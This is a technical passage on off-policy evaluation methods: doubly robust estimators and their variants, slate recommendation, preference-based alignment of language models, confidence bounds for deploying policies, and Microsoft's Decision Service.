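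| Method | Replacement weight ŵ | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DR | w | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Clipping at 10 | the smaller of w and 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| SWITCH, threshold 10 | w up to 10, then 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Optimistic shrinkage, λ = 100 | λw / (w² + λ) | 0.99 | 5 | 0.99 |

*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2016) introduced SWITCH, which uses only the reward model wherever the weight exceeds a threshold. This removes the largest weights but leaves the model's errors there uncorrected. In the help-site example, every record of answer B has a weight of 10, so any threshold below 10 makes SWITCH return DM's wrong answer of 0.50.

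To choose the threshold, Wang and colleagues estimate the variance from the log and add a pessimistic bound on the squared bias. The bound assumes that the reward model is as wrong as possible for every action above the threshold. SWITCH therefore uses the model only when the variance would otherwise exceed this bound.

In their tests on ten classification datasets, the DR version of SWITCH did better overall than IPS, DM and plain DR, sometimes by several orders of magnitude in mean squared error. The gains grew when they added noise to the rewards. DM sometimes beat plain DR by a wide margin, which never happened in the 2011 tests. This is likely because the logging policies differed. The 2011 tests used uniform logging, which kept every weight at or below the number of labels, while Wang and colleagues logged with a trained classifier that could give some labels very small probabilities.

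Wang and colleagues also proved that if contexts are so varied that the same one practically never recurs, and nothing guarantees a good reward model, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of IPS and DR by more than a constant factor. SWITCH can therefore do much better on problems where the reward model is good, but not on every problem. Without contexts, each action's average reward is easy to learn from repetition, and IPS is no longer optimal. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that a version of SWITCH is optimal in that setting, up to a constant factor.

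Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, derived the replacement weights from bounds on the mean squared error. Without assumptions about the reward model's quality, clipped weights are best under their bound, which gives a justification for the clipping that Strehl and colleagues and others already used. A bound that accounts for the model's accuracy leads to optimistic shrinkage, which reduces very large weights almost to zero because a good model makes the correction less necessary.

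In both cases, setting λ to zero gives DM, and a very large λ gives plain DR. Su and colleagues use the data to choose between the two kinds of shrinkage. They tested 108 combinations of dataset, sample size, policy overlap and reward model, and found that their estimators typically beat the alternatives. They also found that a reward-model training method designed for plain DR worked poorly with shrinkage, so an analyst can't choose the model and the weights separately.

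### Lists of items

Search engines and news sites, like the advertising system at Yahoo!, usually show a slate of items. With five positions and ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 possible pages. If the logging policy chose among them uniformly at random, a page that matches the new policy's choice has a weight of 100,000. Shrinking such weights would make the estimate depend almost entirely on the reward model.

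*Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016), which Langford co-authored, presents the main repair for this problem. It assumes that the expected reward of a page is the sum of contributions from its positions. Each contribution can depend on the visitor, the item and the position, but not on the other items. Langford's 2008 method for ads also assumed a simple structure, but it required a record of which ad received each click. The newer method needs only one reward for the whole page, such as how quickly the user found a useful result.

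They call it the pseudoinverse estimator, after the matrix operation in its general form. When the logging policy fills each of the ℓ positions independently, it reduces to

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ ( Σⱼ π(sᵢⱼ|xᵢ)/μ(sᵢⱼ|xᵢ) − ℓ + 1 )

where sᵢⱼ is the item in position j on visit i. In the example with five positions, a page that matches the new policy everywhere has a weight of 5 × 10 − 4 = 46. One match gives a weight of 6, and no matches give −4. Pages that match only in part now carry information, and the average weight is still 1. The average squared weight, which largely determines the variance, falls from 100,000 to 46.

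On data from a search engine, Swaminathan and colleagues estimated two measures of user satisfaction with the whole page. Their method had the lowest error at moderate data sizes, while IPS had high variance and DM had high bias. Su and colleagues later added a reward model and shrinkage to Swaminathan's method.

The pseudoinverse estimator's weak point is its additive assumption. If items interact, the estimator is biased, and a longer log will not remove that bias. For example, two reports of the same football match may each attract readers alone but add little to each other on one page. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) addresses such interactions between positions, and *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024) proposes an estimator meant to reduce variance without a strict assumption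 about how rewards combine.

### From rewards to preferences

Developers of language models often have comparisons instead of rewards. A person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), working without Langford, applied the doubly robust idea to such comparisons in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. The prompt x is the context, and the logging policy is the model that wrote both responses, called the reference policy. The aim is to estimate how often people would prefer the new policy's responses to the reference policy's.

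In place of a reward model, they use a preference model ĝ, which predicts the probability that a person prefers one response to another. For a comparison between responses y₁ and y₂, let z be 1 if the person chose y₁ and 0 otherwise. The estimate averages this quantity over all comparisons:

½ Σⱼ E[ ĝ(x, y, yⱼ) ] + ½ (w₁ − w₂)(z − ĝ(x, y₁, y₂))

Here y is a response from the new policy, j is 1 or 2, and w₁ and w₂ are the importance weights of the two logged responses. The second part corrects the preference model's error, as in ordinary DR. The two weights appear with opposite signs because choosing y₁ also means rejecting y₂. Xu and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate if either the preference model or the estimate of the reference policy is correct.

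They checked this on generated film reviews, where the true preference rate was 0.681. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that lacked the relevant training, or both. The error remained large only when both were wrong, and in that case it hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. The 2011 experiments did not include such a direct test of double robustness.

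When Xu and colleagues used the estimate to train language models, the results depended on the task. In summarising online posts, where the available reference policy was wrong, their method beat seven variants of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard technique that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. An AI judge preferred their method's summaries in 57.5% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the variant. In dialogue, one version of their method only matched standard DPO. On a separate set of general instructions, the method did about as well as the DPO variants designed for noisy preference labels. Their theory assumes that the importance weights stay below a limit, and they clipped the weights to keep training stable.

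## Is an offline estimate enough to put a policy into use?

A new policy's estimated value can exceed the current policy's value by chance. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) argued that when a bad policy would be costly, an estimate alone is not enough to justify deploying it. They proposed a lower confidence bound, which the policy's true value exceeds with a chosen probability. A cautious company would deploy the policy only if this bound is higher than what the current policy earns.

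In the help-site example, suppose answer A solves the visitor's problem 50% of the time. The current policy shows B on 10% of visits, so its success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.51. The DR estimate for always showing B is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.050 at 1,000 records. The usual 95% interval assumes normally distributed errors and extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.10, on either side. Its lower end is 0.502, which is below 0.51, so always showing B could still be slightly worse than the current policy. If the estimate stayed at 0.60, the lower end would reach 0.51 at about 1,200 records.

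These numbers depend on how much risk the site accepts. The lower end of a 95% interval is above the policy's true value in about 2.5% of logs. A site that accepts a 5% risk of this error would subtract only 0.08 from the estimate and could deploy after 1,000 records. If the new policy's true value is 0.60, half of all logs will give a lower estimate, so the site needs about 2,400 records for an 80% chance that the lower end of the 95% interval exceeds 0.51.

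The normal approximation can be poor in small logs. In their 2014 paper, Dudík and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any number of records. With correct propensities and probability at least 1 − δ, the error of DR is at most

2 max{ (1 + M) ln(2/δ)/n, √( (V + Me) ln(2/δ)/n ) }

where M is the largest importance weight, V is the variance of the new policy's expected reward across contexts, and e is the reward model's mean squared error in predicting individual rewards. In the example, M is 10, V is 0 and e is 0.25. The 95% margin is then 0.19 at 1,000 records, and the site needs about 4,600 records to clear 0.51. Dudík and colleagues expected the bound to be too loose in most settings. If the analyst estimates the propensities, the margin must also cover the possible bias, which requires an assumption about how wrong the propensities could be.

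The current policy's value is usually an estimate too. Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2019), in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, noted that the decision to update a live system depends on the difference between the two policies' values. Estimating this difference directly can also reduce the data needed. In the example, a lucky run of successes with B raises both the new policy's estimate and the current policy's average reward, so part of the error cancels. The site would need about 1,100 records, even though it no longer treats 0.51 as known.

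### Choosing the best of many

The margins above apply to a single policy that the analyst chose before looking at the log. Suppose a similar site evaluates 20 candidates, each with a true value of 0.51, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.05. The highest estimate will average about 0.60, even though none of the candidates is an improvement.

One remedy is to widen the margins until they hold for all candidates at once. The simplest way is to divide the accepted error probability by the number of candidates. With the example's variance, this gives:

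| Candidates | Margin at 1,000 records | Records for an estimate of 0.60 to clear 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 5,100 |

Another remedy is to pick the winner on one part of the log and evaluate it on the rest. The ordinary margin then applies, but the estimate is based on fewer records.

The data needed for offline evaluation grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In a live A/B test, each candidate needs its own random group of visitors, so the data needed grows at least in proportion to their number. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016), which Langford co-authored, cited a figure of one billion policies evaluated with the data needed for 21 A/B tests. The natural logarithm of a billion is about 21, so the figure seems to leave out the extra data that importance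 weighting requires. By the paper's own worst-case formulas, the amount of logged data must also grow in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the lowest propensity. If ε is 1%, offline evaluation needs less data than A/B tests only when there are more than roughly a hundred candidates.

### Bounds for logs with large weights

Karampatziakis and colleagues checked how often the normal 95% interval is right. They hid labels in 40 classification datasets, as in the 2011 tests, and computed 60 intervals for each. Only 91.2% of the intervals contained the true value, so they missed it nearly twice as often as they should have.

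Their alternative uses empirical likelihood. It starts with all the distributions of weights and rewards that could plausibly have produced the log, and keeps those whose average importance weight is 1, as it must be when the propensities are correct and coverage holds. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest policy value among these distributions. Because the distributions may include an extreme weight that never appeared in the log, the lower end stays below 1 even if every logged reward was 1.

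These intervals contained the true value 97.5% of the time and were typically about as wide as the normal ones. A more cautious method reached 99.6%, but its intervals were nearly three times as wide. Empirical likelihood's theoretical guarantee applies only as the log grows, so the evidence that it performs well on small logs is experimental. The tests used no reward model, although Karampatziakis and colleagues noted that their estimator could replace the IPS part of DR.

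They then trained policies to maximise the lower bound. With six of the seven ways of randomising the logged actions, this approach beat a strong existing method on more datasets than it lost on. With the seventh, it won on four datasets and lost on ten.

Thomas and colleagues studied sequences of decisions, where the weights of successive actions multiply. In one simulated task, a car had to get up a hill, and each run scored between 0 and 1. After weighting, a score could in principle exceed two billion, although the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Many standard bounds depend on the largest possible value, so they are useless here.

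They capped the weighted scores. Like the cutoff that Strehl and colleagues used, a cap can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. They chose the cap using a twentieth of the data and computed the bound on the rest. Their 95% lower bound was 0.154, compared with 0.055, −129,703 and −5,831,000 for three existing methods. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, they built a learning algorithm that lets the user set a minimum performance and limits the probability of returning a policy that falls below it.

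### The Decision Service

All these bounds assume that the log is correct. Agarwal and colleagues built the Decision Service at Microsoft partly because they had seen many incorrect logs. The service randomises some choices and records the context, the action and its probability at the moment of the decision. It adds the reward later, after waiting equally long for every action, which was ten minutes on the news site MSN. Without a fixed wait, articles that attract quick clicks would look better than they are. If no reward arrives in time, the service records a default such as zero.

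Some of the faults they had seen are easy to miss. MSN's editors sometimes lock an article in place, which overrides the system's choice. If the log then pairs the editors' article with the probability of the system's original choice, the propensity is wrong. In other cases, a separate process updates a user's browsing history after the decision but before the next policy is trained.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of faults by introducing them into a day of MSN data. They trained a policy on the faulty 80% of the log and compared its estimated performance there with its estimated performance on the intact 20%.

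| Fault in the training data | Discrepancy between the two estimates |
|---|---|
| None | Within 5% |
| Browsing history reset to default values in 20% of records | 1.2 times |
| Clicks on two popular articles arrive early | 1.3 times |
| User demographics deleted | 2.4 times |
| 10% of actions overridden, probabilities left unchanged | 3.0 times |
| Chosen action included in the context | 8.7 times |

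Both estimates in each comparison are offline, so the 5% figure does not show how well an offline estimate predicts live performance. In live A/B tests on MSN's homepage, the service raised the click rate by more than 25% over the editors' ordering in one segment, and by 5.3% in another with ten times the traffic. The media site Complex gained more than 30%. But Agarwal and colleagues did not compare these live results with offline estimates for the same policies, so Li and colleagues' comparison of replayed and live click rates at Yahoo! is still better evidence that offline estimates are accurate.

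Microsoft later offered a similar service called Azure Personalizer. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation*, customers could not set up new instances from 20 September 2023. Microsoft set the service to retire on 1 October 2026.

### What a correct log leaves out

Even a perfect log covers only the period in which the site collected it. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it on the next two days without updating it. On the second day, its click rate was 73% of the rate for a policy trained on that day's data. On the third day, the figure fell to 46%. A confidence interval computed from the first day's log would not account for this decline, however many records the log contained.

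In a tutorial talk that promoted the Decision Service, Langford showed a chart of a model losing value over three days, under the heading "The world changes!" He rated contextual bandits as "ok" in a changing world, and his slides described a method that randomises actions and records the probability of each one. The Decision Service kept randomising after deployment because conditions change. At MSN, it picked an article at random for a third of decisions and updated its policy every five minutes. These random choices let the site keep comparing the policy with alternatives and withdraw it if it falls behind, but they also show many visitors an article the policy would not have picked.

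Harms that the reward does not measure are harder to notice. Langford's slides described the reward signal in contextual bandits as only "rightish". If the reward is a click, a click on a misleading headline counts as much as one on a useful article, and more data only makes the estimated click rate more precise. If the log records another outcome, such as complaints, the analyst can use the same propensities to estimate that too. But a log of single visits can't show how people react after weeks under the new policy. MSN therefore also tracked the number and length of users' sessions during its live tests, and both held steady or improved.

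The proof with two identical logs shows why actions the old policy never tried remain a problem. On a news site, these include showing any article published after the log ended. The lower bound of Thomas and colleagues remains valid even for these actions, because they in effect count as earning nothing. Using the bound can stop a company from deploying a policy without evidence, but it may also lead the company to reject an excellent one.

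### Language models

When the policy is a language model, each action is a whole response. The response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words, so small differences between models multiply. If a new model gives every token in a 500-token response a 2% higher probability than the old model, the importance weight is about 20,000. If every probability is 2% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. Companies that offer a model over the internet often don't reveal these probabilities. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, do without them by giving more weight to old, human-rated responses that are close in meaning to the new model's responses.

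Offline estimates can also be biased when users choose the model themselves. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, gave the example of a reader who likes concise writing, picks a model known for it and rates its summaries highly. If the log doesn't record this preference, the model's high ratings partly reflect who chose it. Estimating propensities from the recorded context would not remove the bias.

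Their solution uses a small experiment that assigns models at random. The analyst uses it to learn how people rate a given response to a given prompt, then runs each candidate model on stored prompts and averages the predicted ratings of its responses. Jin and Syrgkanis proved that this gives the right answer without the log, as long as the experiment covers the kinds of responses the models produce and users affect a response only through the recorded input. The proof applies only to single responses, not to longer conversations. The log can still make the estimates more precise.

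They tested this on 48 news articles with 20 candidate models, creating artificial logs and experiments from stored summaries that a language model had rated. They measured how far the rating of the model they recommended for each article fell short of the best available. With a log of 2,000 records and only 20 experimental ratings, the shortfall was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using both. With 200 ratings, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128 for the combination. The log alone also gave 0.0128, so the confounding did little damage in this test.

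The doubly robust correction often made the estimates of each model's overall value worse. With a reward model fitted only to the experiment, the RMSE was 0.084 for DM and 0.161 for DR. The experiments' 100 to 800 ratings were split among the candidate models, which left few for correcting each one. But when the reward model was fitted only to the confounded log, DR reduced the RMSE from 0.048 to 0.039.

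### A no-harm rule for best-of-N selection

Importance weights are much easier to handle when the new policy is a simple modification of the old one. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N always raises the expected score, but it can make the responses worse if the program rewards the wrong features. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, developed a doubly robust estimate of the selected responses' actual quality.

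If ties are negligible, the importance weight of a logged response is N × F^(N−1), where F is the fraction of the model's responses that score lower. The analyst can estimate the weight by sampling more responses from the model and scoring them, without knowing token probabilities. With N = 256, a response that scores higher than 99% of the others has a weight of about 20, while one that scores higher than 90% has a weight near zero. The offline estimate therefore depends on a small part of the log when N is large.

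In a simulation with N = 256 and a deliberately wrong reward model, the direct method (DM) had a bias of 0.369, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true value. The doubly robust (DR) estimator had a bias of 0.003, and 94% of its intervals did. But the DR intervals were 0.455 wide on average, which may be too wide to support a decision.

Schweisthal and colleagues choose N by computing a lower bound on each candidate value's improvement over N = 1. They make the margins wide enough for all the bounds to hold at once. They pick the value with the highest bound if that bound is positive, and otherwise keep N = 1. As the log grows, the probability that this rule picks a value worse than N = 1 is at most the error rate the analyst has chosen, but this isn't guaranteed for a small log.

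They also used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three language models and two scoring programs. They stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 problems and treated one response per problem as logged, with known correctness. With N = 256, intervals from weighting alone were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as those from DR. They then tested the selection rule on a strong model paired with a scoring program that could lower its accuracy. The rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest DR estimate, and both did much better than always using N = 256.

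### Tests on fixed prompts

Many teams that build products on language models test a new version offline by running it on a fixed set of prompts and grading the answers, often with another language model. This isn't off-policy evaluation, because it doesn't use recorded user reactions to estimate how users would respond to the new version. In *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (November 2026), Schultzberg examined when Spotify or another company could rely on such tests and skip the A/B test.

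To estimate how likely a change with a given offline score is to harm users, the team needs a record of past changes with both their offline scores and their effects on users. This works only if the next change resembles the past ones. An offline gain from a new prompt may correspond to a different effect on users than the same gain from switching to another language model. Schultzberg also assumes that the grading errors don't depend on which version produced the answer.

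Noise in both measurements can hide a strong relationship. In Schultzberg's example, the offline test appears to explain 24% of the variation in the effects on users, but the true figure is 60%. But correcting for noise doesn't guarantee a useful test. The accompanying paper, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), includes an illustration with data from the website Upworthy. The offline measure was precise but only weakly related to the outcome for users, and the decision rule approved none of the changes.

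The relationship can also weaken over time, and a team that stops running A/B tests won't have the data to notice. A team that wants to keep relying on offline scores therefore has to keep testing some changes on users, including changes that score well offline.
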